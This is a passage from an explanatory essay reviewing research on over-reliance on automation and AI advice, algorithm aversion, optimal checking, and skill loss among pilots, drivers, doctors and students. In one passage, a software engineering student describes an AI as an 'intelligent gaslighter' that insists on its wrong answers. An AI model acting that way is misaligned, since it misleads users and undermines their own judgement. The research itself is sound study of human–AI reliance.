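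Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who gave 936 examples of using generative AI in their jobs. Workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those more confident in themselves reported more. These self-reports may not match what people actually checked, since the pilots remembered signs of fire that were never there. A worker who trusts an AI with routine emails may also be right not to think hard about them.

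Doctors followed faulty chatbot advice in a randomised trial. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. This group scored 73% on average, against 85% for the other half. If the errors lowered scores only on the three faulty cases, the drop was about 23 percentage points in each. All of the physicians had taken a course on using AI, but this did not prevent the drop. However, the trial was small, and the physicians had no patient to examine or question, as they normally would, for other evidence.

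### Puzzles with a planted wrong answer

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports the largest set of chatbot experiments. Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny. Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2), and Shaw and Nave add AI as a "System 3" outside the brain.

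Their participants worked on seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with AI access could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Because the researchers planted the errors, the results show how people respond to wrong answers, not how often GPT-4o makes them.

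The first experiment had 359 participants, 121 of them without the chatbot. The others consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles.

| First experiment | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct answers without the chatbot | 45.8% |
| Correct answers when the chatbot was set to be right | 71.0% |
| Correct answers when the chatbot was set to be wrong | 31.5% |
| Right answers followed, when consulted | 92.7% |
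| Wrong answers followed, when consulted | 79.8% |

The last figure overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones that intuition suggests, and people without it got 54% of the puzzles wrong, many of them presumably in the same way. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better guide. People consulted the chatbot on 52.8% of the puzzles for which it was set to be wrong. If those who didn't consult it answered as they would have without it, the whole fall of 14.3 points came from the consultations, and people lost about 27 right answers in every 100 consultations of a wrong chatbot (14.3 ÷ 0.528). This is also the figure to compare with the pathologists' 7%, since both measure right judgements lost to bad advice, though the tasks have little else in common.

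Shaw and Nave also found that people who enjoy effortful thinking consulted the chatbot less, but when they did consult it, they were not reliably less likely to accept a wrong answer. Trust in AI predicted both consulting the chatbot and accepting its wrong answers. A person one standard deviation higher in trust had about 3.5 times the odds of accepting a wrong answer. This suggests that people consult the chatbot partly to save effort and accept its answers partly because they believe it is capable.

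In the second experiment, 485 people had access to the chatbot, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Those with the time limit used the chatbot on 50% of the puzzles, against 54% for those with unlimited time, and accepted wrong answers at about the same rate (72% against 75%). If people consult a machine mainly to save effort, the time limit should have made them use it more. But typing a question also takes time, so the limit may have made it harder to ask the chatbot as well as to think.

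In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave offered some of the 450 participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% among the others, but still accepted more than half. Shaw and Nave attribute the improvement to renewed deliberation. But the feedback also showed participants that the chatbot made mistakes, so lower trust, the money, or both may explain it.

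Shaw and Nave distinguish surrender from automation bias by saying that in surrender the person stops deliberating altogether. Answers and confidence ratings cannot show that directly, because someone who reads the chatbot's explanation, thinks about it and finds it convincing leaves the same record as someone who copies the number. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), their theory holds that System 3 influences today's decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do, which is much more than seven puzzles can establish.

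An aid can also lead people to answer when they would otherwise have admitted they didn't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes an experiment in which people could get advice that was usually wrong. Access to it made them less willing to suspend judgement, even when accuracy was rewarded. The paper argues that this cannot be sensible delegation, because the tool was unreliable. Relying on it did lead to poor results, but asking for advice may still have been reasonable for people who had received good answers from chatbots elsewhere, at least until they found out that this advice was usually wrong.

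### What fluent text changes

People follow wrong machine advice even when it isn't fluently written. Skitka's students followed about 65% of the wrong instructions from an aid that gave only short directives, although they had perfectly accurate gauges beside it. Shaw and Nave name fluency as a likely cause of surrender, but they did not compare a well-written wrong answer with a bare one. The argument that text makes over-reliance worse therefore rests on how text differs from an alarm or a gauge.

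Machines differ in what a person can check their output against. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, argues that many errors of judgement in electronic cockpits are failures to notice that one indication is inconsistent with the rest. She cites the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg, whose pilots apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees but had the autopilot in a mode that treated the setting as a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. Other displays could have exposed the error. A chatbot's answer and its explanation usually agree, but they come from the same source, so their agreement is poor evidence that either is right. To get independent evidence, a person has to look the matter up or work it out again, and people often use a chatbot to avoid doing so.

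An explanation can also leave people feeling that they understand. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, average confidence was 77% among people with the chatbot and 65% among those without, although about half of the answers available from it were wrong. In the third experiment, which measured confidence after each puzzle, people were about as confident when the chatbot was set to be wrong as when it was set to be right. A wrong explanation can keep people from questioning the machine, whereas a pilot who hears a false alarm may still wonder why it sounded.

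When the output is text, a user who objects may also get a further argument for the same wrong answer. In interviews and focus groups for *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), software engineering students described how they had stopped evaluating what AI produced. One called it an "intelligent gaslighter" and described its manner as "I'm right you're wrong trust me on this". Another student, stuck on a problem, turned to a new model and got a concise explanation of why the earlier answer was wrong. The correction worked, but because the student had not been able to solve the problem alone, they had little basis for judging the second explanation except that it sounded better than the first.

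## When relying on the machine is reasonable

Checking a machine takes time and attention, and nearly every check of a reliable machine finds nothing wrong, so a busy person should check it only now and then. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki used this point to criticize research on complacency in *Attention and complacency* (2000). They argued that even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures, so misses alone do not prove complacency.

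Suppose a fault shows on a gauge for ten seconds and then disappears, as in the 1993 gauge experiment. A person who glances at the gauge every 20 seconds will catch only half of these faults, however alert they are at each glance. Whether that person is complacent depends on how often they should have been looking, which we cannot determine from the number of faults they missed.

Moray and Inagaki wanted researchers to work out an optimal checking rate and then compare how often people check with it. People who check less than the optimum are complacent, and Moray later used the term "sceptical" for those who check more. Aerossurance, an aviation consultancy, quotes the pair's objection that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for what may be the fault of poor system design.

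### Working out an optimal rate

An optimal rate is hard to calculate even for a simple simulation. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency*, Bagheri and Jamieson tried to calculate one for the gauges, steering and fuel tasks of the 1993 experiment. They assumed that a person can look at only one task at a time, and at most once per second. To find out how often people needed to look at each task, they had them look at it in time with a metronome and recorded how well they did.

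From these trials they fitted a cost curve to each task. The cost is 1 if the person never looks and 0 if they look every second. With *x*, *y* and *z* as the number of looks per second at the gauges, the steering and the fuel, the best strategy makes

cost of gauges(*x*) + cost of steering(*y*) + cost of fuel(*z*)

as small as possible, while *x* + *y* + *z* stays at or below 1. The answer was to look at the gauges about every 4.3 seconds, the steering every 1.5 seconds and the fuel every 8.5 seconds. It was almost the same whether the machine caught 87.5% of faults or 56.25%.

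That follows largely from the scoring, though it seems to contradict the idea that a more reliable machine needs less checking. Bagheri and Jamieson measured the percentage of the machine's failures that a person missed, so missing two failures out of two counted the same as missing seven out of seven. If they had given every missed failure equal weight, it would have made sense to check the more reliable machine less often.

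Bagheri and Jamieson then compared the optimum with the eye movements of 24 people from one of their earlier experiments. People whose machine had constant, high reliability looked at the gauges too little at first. By the eighth of twelve ten-minute blocks, they were looking about as efficiently as the other groups, though they still detected fewer failures. Bagheri and Jamieson took the improvement as evidence against complacency, because other researchers expected complacency to grow as people spent longer with a reliable machine. But by Moray and Inagaki's standard, these people were complacent in the early blocks.

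Even this model left out things that matter in a simulation, such as people's tendency to look at a fuel gauge more often as the level nears its limit. A cockpit has many more instruments, and its systems fail so rarely that nobody can measure what share of failures a given checking rate would catch. Someone would also have to decide how much worse it is to miss an engine fault than to answer the radio late. Bagheri and Jamieson avoided that problem by telling participants the three tasks mattered equally.

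### When a check pays for itself

The calculation is easier for a single decision, such as whether to check one output before acting on it. A check is worth making if

probability that the output is wrong × chance that the check catches the error × loss avoided > cost of the check.

Suppose a program is wrong once in 1,000 uses, a check catches 90% of its errors, and an uncaught error wastes two hours, or 7,200 seconds. A check then saves 0.001 × 0.9 × 7,200 ≈ 6.5 seconds on average. If the check takes ten seconds, it takes more time than it saves, and a sensible person will skip it. If the program is wrong once in 500 uses, the same check saves an average of 13 seconds and is worth making. The check breaks even when the program is wrong about once in 650 uses.

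Few users could tell from experience which of these two programs they had. After *n* uses without an error, a user can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. A thousand faultless uses are consistent with an error rate as high as 3 in 1,000, and at that rate each check would save about 19 seconds on average. It would take nearly 2,000 faultless uses to be confident that the ten-second check takes more time than it saves. People who stop checking after a few good weeks may be right, but those weeks alone aren't enough evidence for them to know.

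Some safety specialists would describe such decisions in terms of risk instead of complacency. According to Aerossurance, Gemma Innes-Jones proposed in 2012 that investigators ask whether a person failed to see a risk or saw it and accepted it. In the formula, the first person uses the wrong probability or loss, while the second uses the right figures but thinks the check is not worth making. Better information might help the first person but would not change the second person's decision.

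Whether it is reasonable to rely on a machine also depends on whose losses count. A scheduler might use a program to prepare a timetable for 40 colleagues, each of whom will waste two hours if it is wrong. With one error in 1,000 timetables, a ten-second check saves the colleagues a total of 40 × 6.5 = 260 seconds on average, more than four minutes, but saves the scheduler nothing. A scheduler who counts only their own time will never check, even if the program is wrong every week, so a decision that is rational for the scheduler can be bad for everyone else. Staff can also check too much if their employer punishes missed errors harshly but ignores the hours spent on needless checks.

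Researchers who study advice from AI systems often use a stricter standard. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experimental papers on how well people tell right AI advice from wrong. They call reliance appropriate only if a person can tell the two apart and acts accordingly, so someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system does not qualify, even if the results are good. This standard is useful for judging whether the person adds anything to the machine's output, but a person can fail it and still be reasonable, because someone who sensibly skips a ten-second check will still accept the occasional wrong output.

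### Counting what people check

Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues answered part of Moray and Inagaki's objection by measuring how much people checked, separately from whether they missed anything. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey had people supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something went wrong, an aid diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The readings that could confirm or contradict the diagnosis stayed hidden until a person opened them, so the experimenters could record which ones each person looked at before accepting it. They also knew which readings a person had to check to verify each diagnosis fully.

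All groups, including people who had seen the aid fail in training, opened fewer readings than full verification required. This is better evidence of too little checking than a missed fault, because it doesn't depend on whether the aid was wrong. But it only partly answers Moray and Inagaki, because full verification is not necessarily optimal. People with other tasks might reasonably open four readings out of six if the aid was nearly always right.

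Skipped checks also did not account for every error. Some people in these experiments opened every reading they needed and still accepted a wrong diagnosis, which researchers call *looking without seeing*. Suppose the aid reports a leak, and a person opens the flow reading, which is normal. To catch the mistake, they must remember what the flow would be if there were a leak, compare it with the reading and conclude that the aid is wrong. Someone who already believes the diagnosis may open the reading routinely, without making the comparison. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute such errors to attention, but a person might also notice the discrepancy and explain it away. A record of opened readings would look the same in either case.

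A check is worth less when people look without seeing, because they are less likely to catch an error. If the chance of catching one is 45% instead of 90%, a ten-second check of the program that errs once in 500 uses saves only 6.5 seconds on average, so it is no longer worth doing. Telling people to check more often will then mostly waste their time, unless they also get better at comparing what they find with what the machine has told them.

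### How good an aid has to be

Sometimes there is no time to check, and the only choice is whether to have the aid. In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (2001), Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder had pilots deal with ice in a flight simulator. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can both cause a stall, in which a surface no longer produces enough lift, but they call for nearly opposite responses. Pilots have little time to work out which it is, and mistaking one for the other can make things worse.

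The stall rate was 30% without an aid, 18% with correct advice and as much as 89% with wrong advice. If *r* is the share of cases in which the aid is right, the stall rate with the aid is 18*r* + 89(1 − *r*) per cent, which equals 30% when *r* = 59 ÷ 71, or about 83%. If the aid were right less often than that, pilots would stall more with it than without it.

In general, an aid breaks even when

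*r* = harm of wrong advice ÷ (harm of wrong advice + benefit of right advice),

with both measured against working alone. Here the harm is 59 percentage points and the benefit is 12. The same formula can be applied to Skitka's students, who gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events their aid handled well and lost about 6 on the other 12. That is a benefit of 12.5 points per event and a harm of 50, so their aid needed to be right 80% of the time. It was right 88% of the time, which is why they came out ahead overall.

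The 83% is sensitive to the stall rate used for wrong advice, which is the worst from the experiment. If wrong advice had raised the stall rate to 60%, the break-even point would have been 71%. The calculation also assumes that pilots would follow a poor aid as readily as a good one. They might learn to distrust an aid that was wrong one time in five, and suffer less when it failed. An aid can also be accurate enough on average while being wrong most of the time in the unusual conditions where pilots most need it.

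Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon looked for a general threshold in *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (2007). They combined results from 20 studies of machines that diagnose or warn, and found that people did worse with a machine than without one when its reliability was below roughly 70%. This threshold is an average over tasks in which errors have very different consequences, so it can't be used to judge whether a particular aid is safe. For example, an icing aid that was right 75% of the time would be above the threshold but still cause more stalls than it prevented.

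Such a threshold is a problem for the view that reliance is usually reasonable. People can ignore a bad aid, and it should then do no harm beyond the distraction, so those who do worse with an aid than without one are relying on it too much. Their reliance may be excusable if nobody has told them how often the aid is wrong. But Moray and Inagaki's objection applies best to machines that rarely fail, not to one that is wrong a third of the time.

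### Rejecting a machine that is right

People can also make worse decisions by ignoring accurate machines. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to prefer human judgement to an algorithm's even when the algorithm is more accurate. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in 2015 after experiments in which people made forecasts, such as predicting business students' performance from their application records. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or an algorithm's. Those who had seen the algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform a person. They had also seen it make mistakes, which they seemed to forgive less readily than human ones.

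Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found that people who had not seen an algorithm err gave more weight to advice when told it came from the algorithm than when told the same advice came from people. Aversion to algorithms is therefore not a general dislike of machines. A person may start with too much faith in a machine and then abandon it after seeing one mistake, although one mistake is little evidence of how often the machine is wrong.

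Rejecting a correct machine output can do as much harm as following a wrong one. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites this as a case in which a crew rejected a combat system's correct identification of an airliner. But according to the US Navy's inquiry, the system's data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported that it was descending, so they may have misread the display under stress rather than distrusted it.

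Kahn and colleagues also measured both kinds of error in an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age who had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. On the easier images, the cadets switched to the AI system's wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Kahn and colleagues counted the cadets as rejecting its right answer in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%.

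The rejection figures are probably much too high. The number of trials suggests that they include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice, and who therefore had nothing to change. A rough correction is possible for the cadets:

- They had 516 easy trials with the AI system, about 258 of them with right advice. In practice rounds, they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, so they probably agreed with the right advice from the start in about 199 trials and disagreed in about 59.
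- They switched in only 29 of the trials with right advice, which leaves about 30 real rejections, or half of the disagreements.
- With wrong advice, they would have disagreed in about 199 trials, and they gave way in 20, or 10%.

On this estimate, cadets who disagreed with the AI system kept a wrong answer about half the time and gave up a right one about a tenth of the time. The practice rounds had no time limit, so the cadets were probably less accurate in the timed trials, which would widen the gap. If their accuracy was 60%, then by the same calculation they would have kept a wrong answer about 72% of the time and given up a right one about 13% of the time.

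Keeping their own answers was also a good policy for the cadets. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice would be right, so it was right about half the time, no better than guessing between the two possible answers. On their own, the cadets were right more often. They could not have known how poor the advice was, but a cadet who ignored all of it would have lost nothing on average, even after rejecting correct advice whenever it differed from their own answer.

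The cadets switched more often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested than when they were told it was still being tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while the public hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets responded sensibly to what they had been told, although the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education made the cadets better calibrated. However, they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and could not rule out other differences between the groups.

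### What people add to a machine

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. If people could tell when to follow a machine and when to overrule it, the two together would do better than either alone. Adding AI tended to help where people were better than the AI system, but adding a person tended to make the result worse where the AI system was better.

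Simple arithmetic can produce this pattern. Suppose a machine answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 70% correctly, and their errors are independent. In 100 questions, they will disagree on 34 on average, with the machine right in 27 and the person right in 7. A person who can't tell these cases apart and defers to the machine in half of them will get 80% of all the questions right. That is 10 points better than working alone and 10 points worse than always following the machine. Overruling the machine improves accuracy only if the person can pick out the cases in which it is wrong. Believing their own answer is right is not enough, because they believe that in all 34.

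The averages cannot show how much of the loss comes from rejecting good advice and how much from accepting bad advice. A randomised trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) suggests under-reliance in at least one setting. They gave 50 physicians difficult written cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, against 74% for those with their usual reference works. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points more than the physicians without it. Some physicians may have rejected its correct suggestions, but others may never have obtained them, because the researchers wrote the prompts when GPT-4 worked alone and the physicians had to write their own.

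## How skills fade when machines do the work

People who rely on a machine for a task get less practice at it, even when relying on the machine is sensible. Bainbridge expected operators to lose their skill this way, and researchers now call the result *deskilling*. They use the word for three different things. An experienced person may lose an ability. A beginner may never acquire it, which Raja-Elie Abdulnour and colleagues called "never-skilling" in a 2025 review of AI in medical training. Or someone used to the machine may do worse without it for a short time and then recover.

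Suppose a doctor finds growths in 30 of every 100 patients, works with a machine for a year, and then finds them in only 24 when the machine is off. If the doctor finds 30 again within two weeks, they had only fallen out of the habit of searching carefully, but if they stay at 24 until they retrain, they have lost skill. A younger colleague who trained with the machine may also find 24, having never been able to find more. Because a single test gives the same result in all three cases, researchers need a test from before the machine arrived to show a loss, and another later to rule out a passing effect. To show that beginners fail to learn the skill, researchers have to compare them with similar beginners who had no machine.

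In the 1993 gauge experiment, the constant group lagged after the experimenters switched the machine off. Lost skill cannot explain the lag, because nobody forgets how to read four gauges in a few half-hour sessions.

### Flying by hand

Skill loss is easiest to see when people stop doing a task altogether. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots until they could fly well on instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but were much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of steps and picturing where the aircraft was.

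Airline pilots hand much of their work to automation, but they can still practise by switching it off or by following what it does. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested how this affects their skills. Sixteen working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, flew a simulator with varying amounts of automation.

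The 16 pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound, though only two said they at least sometimes practised flying without both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows how to steer). On the arrival, pilots with neither aid missed 15% of their assigned speeds by more than 10 knots, compared with 8% on autopilot, and 10% of their assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet, compared with 2%. With so few pilots, these differences could be due to chance.

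Loss of manual skill can't explain one result, in which the pilots did better with less automation. When they broke off a landing and climbed away, they missed 38% of their assigned speeds if they steered by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle on, but only 6% with the flight director off. Based on a similar pattern during the arrival, Casner and colleagues suspected that the automatic throttle, or pilots' understanding of it, causes trouble when the autopilot is off.

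The pilots did much worse at the mental work. Without the computer that stores the route and tracks the aircraft along it, they had to navigate by radio beacons. Fifteen of the 16 could tune a beacon, and 15 could fly to it, but only one completed the arrival, approach and climb-away without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point for breaking off the landing by two nautical miles or more, and three descended below the minimum altitude. They still knew how to work the equipment, but they went wrong when they failed to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what had to happen next.

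The experimenters also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and then made instruments fail. Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong. But when the altimeter lagged, only 69% visibly compared it with another, and 75% strayed from their altitude. When all the airspeed readings were false, 15 of the 16 pilots followed them until the stall warning went off, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times.

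Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they could not measure a loss of skill directly. Loss is still the most likely explanation for the navigation errors, since all 16 pilots recalled thorough training with beacons and none still practised. The case is weaker for instrument failures, because pilots who said they still practised handling puzzling readings did no better than the rest. Many may never have acquired a general skill at it. Some of the errors may also have been a temporary effect of losing, without notice, a warning system the pilots expected to work. A second session could have shown whether they recovered.

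About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the navigation computer and 5% without it, and pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots' skill decays when they stop following the route while the computer flies it, and that following along preserves it. But pilots whose minds wander easily may also have paid less attention during the test, whatever their skill.

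Matthew Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) had 66 airline pilots fly by hand in a simulator. Those who had recently done more hand-flying performed better, most clearly in holding their speed. This suggests that even well-learned manual skills fade somewhat without practice. But the study compared different pilots, and those who enjoy hand-flying and are good at it may choose to do more of it.

### Finding one's way

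It is also hard to tell cause from effect in research on satnav, because people who navigate badly have more reason to use it. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, estimated the lifetime hours of satnav use of 50 young drivers in Montreal and asked them to learn two computer mazes without it. The drivers could remember a target either by its position among landmarks or as a set of moves, such as "go straight ahead, then skip a path". Psychologists call the landmark method *spatial memory*. It lets people work out a new route when the usual one is closed.

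Drivers who had used satnav for more hours relied less on landmarks (a correlation of −0.20), drew poorer maps of the maze (−0.22) and noticed fewer landmarks (−0.26). These links are weak, since a correlation of −0.22 means that satnav hours account for only about 5% of the variation in how well people drew the maps. Dahmani and Bohbot calculated 33 correlations between satnav habits and maze performance, and nine were statistically significant.

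Three years later, researchers retested 13 of the drivers. Those who had used satnav more in the meantime had declined more in map drawing (−0.52) and in learning from their mistakes in one of the mazes (−0.68). Only this part of the study could show a loss, because it compared people with their earlier selves. But with so few people, a bad day for two or three of them could change the result a lot.

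Dahmani and Bohbot argued that satnav caused the decline, using people's ratings of their own sense of direction as evidence. Lifetime satnav use was unrelated to these ratings (0.07), so heavy users did not seem to be making up for a sense of direction they thought was poor. This argument works only if people know how well they navigate, and in this study they apparently did not. Their ratings were unrelated to performance in one maze and went with *lower* scores on a key test in the other. A driver with a poor spatial memory might therefore use satnav more, because trips without it tend to go wrong, and still report a good sense of direction. In the follow-up, the link between satnav hours and changes in self-rating could have been anything from −0.92 to 0.98, a range too wide to rule out any explanation.

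*GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 23 studies and combined the results of 18. People who used satnav more knew less about the places they had travelled through (−0.18) and rated their sense of direction lower (−0.25). Satnav use had no significant link with how well people found their way (0.07), but this is weak evidence about skill because nearly all of the experiments behind it tested people with satnav switched on.

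All five studies in the review that compared people by how much they used satnav found that heavier users knew less about places. In six experiments, researchers assigned people to explore a place either with satnav or with a map, other directions or nothing. Two found that satnav users learned less, two found that they did better on at least one measure, and two found no difference. The comparisons of habits cannot show whether using satnav reduces people's knowledge or whether people who know less use it more, and the experiments that could show this had mixed results. Miola and colleagues also judged most of the studies to have a moderate or high risk of bias. Even a clear result from such experiments would show only that people fail to learn a particular place while following instructions, not that they become worse at learning places in general.

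*GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* reports that healthy older adults who depended more on satnav rated their sense of direction lower but did no worse on objective navigation tests. They may use satnav because they lack confidence. Learning to find their way decades before it existed may also have protected their skill.

### Doctors who find fewer growths

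The best-known recent claim of skill loss comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of quality is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. As part of a trial, they used it on some days and not on others. In its main analysis, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the system arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI by the same 19 doctors. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.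 The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true drop could be small or very large.

The doctors found adenomas in 145 of the 648 later patients, when at their old rate they would have found them in about 184. The five women among the doctors account for about two-thirds of this shortfall. Their rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. Rates also fell the most at the clinics where they had been highest. A more ordinary quarter tends to follow an unusually good one even if nothing has changed (*regression to the mean*), and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the drop.

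The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics could take more people from their waiting lists. In the later period they did 1,382 examinations of the kind studied, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier period. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the result hardly changed. But they did not know why 37% of the patients had come for an examination, or how long the doctors spent looking. Busier doctors might have looked more quickly. Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, who warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

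The later examinations *with* AI add to the doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, down from 28.4% before the system arrived. Similar systems had raised detection by about 8 percentage points on average in earlier trials, so if neither the doctors nor the patients had changed, the rate should have been around 36%. The later patients may have had fewer growths, or the doctors may have begun to search less carefully whether the system was on or off. If AI makes doctors less careful in this way, trials exaggerate its benefit, as Budzyń and colleagues point out, because the doctors in the comparison group have already become worse.

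Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had been practising for nearly 28 years on average and had used the system only on some days over about three months. Budzyń and colleagues consider whether the doctors' skills might have drifted for other reasons, and answer that such experienced people would be unlikely to change much in so short a time. That reasoning also counts against a loss of skill through AI. But how hard the doctors searched could change within weeks, and might change back as quickly if the clinics removed the system. The study has no later test to check this. It also can't show whether trainees fail to learn, because all 19 doctors had finished their training.

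Other evidence suggests that using AI does not erode doctors' skills. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study "a reassuring signal" about colonoscopy with AI. Budzyń and colleagues themselves want randomised trials in which the same doctors work with and without the system.

### Learning with an AI assistant

Experiments on programmers and students can test whether using an assistant weakens skills, because they assign the assistant at random. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), in a study from the AI company Anthropic, had 52 mostly junior programmers complete short tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without the assistant. The group that had used the assistant averaged 50%, and the group that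 had coded by hand averaged 67%. The assistant group finished the tasks about two minutes faster, a difference that could be due to chance.

The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code. People who worked by hand had run into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Those who asked it to explain ideas, or questioned it about the code it wrote, scored 65% or more, while those who left the work to it scored below 40%. But each group had only a few people, and participants chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable programmers may have asked more questions.

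Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey, who practised mathematics and then sat an exam without help. Students who had an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than students with only their books and notes, but scored 17% lower in the exam. They did not think they had learned less. A second version, which gave hints instead of answers, raised practice scores by 127%, and its users did about as well in the exam as students with no chatbot. This version also had the teachers' solutions, so its better result may come partly from giving fewer wrong answers.

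An assistant can also improve learning. Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with well-taught physics classes at Harvard and found that students learned about twice as much from the tutor. Kestin's team had built the tutor to take students through a lesson one step at a time, whereas the Turkish students with the ordinary chatbot could ask for the answer.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the wider research, that assistance often raises performance at the time but leaves later unaided ability the same or lower, depending on how people use it. The paper notes that experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, while companies' records of how millions of people use AI show what those people produce rather than what they learn. It therefore does not claim that AI is eroding learning across society.

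The people in these experiments were learning something new and were tested soon afterwards. The results are good evidence that a beginner can finish a task without acquiring the skill, but they cannot show whether the beginners would have caught up by the following week, or whether a programmer with 20 years' experience forgets how to program after using an assistant for two years.

### What governs decay

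Skills fade more the longer people go without using them. Winfred Arthur and colleagues (1998) combined studies of people who had stopped doing a task they had learned. After more than a year, performance had dropped by about 1.4 standard deviations on average. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical person after such a gap does worse than about 92% of people did before it. Automation usually leaves people some practice, so a working pilot or doctor would probably lose less skill than this.

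The type of skill also matters. Arthur and colleagues found that physical tasks held up better than mental ones, in line with the 1971 and 2014 results on pilots. This is a problem for automation because many machines take over calculating, tracking and diagnosing, the skills that fade fastest. The loss is also easy to overlook, because a pilot who lands smoothly by hand once a month may feel in good practice even though landing doesn't exercise the ability to work out the aircraft's position from a chart.

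How well someone first learned a skill affects how long it lasts. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result on hand-flying applies to pilots who once mastered it, and may not hold for later generations who train less on the basic controls. People also relearn something they once knew well faster than they first learned it, as Hermann Ebbinghaus showed with lists of syllables in the 1880s. A rusty expert may need only a refresher, while someone who learned with the machine from the start would have to learn the skill from scratch. If so, the effects on beginners matter more in the long run than the effects on today's experts, although the Polish study of experts has received much of the attention.

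### Skills that people can give up

Losing a skill can be harmless when few people still need it, as with shoeing a horse. *Being where?*, a philosophical article on wayfinding, objects to describing satnav as deskilling at all. It treats wayfinding as an activity that combines people, devices and surroundings, so satnav changes what each contributes. On this view, doing badly in a maze without satnav is like doing badly at arithmetic without paper.

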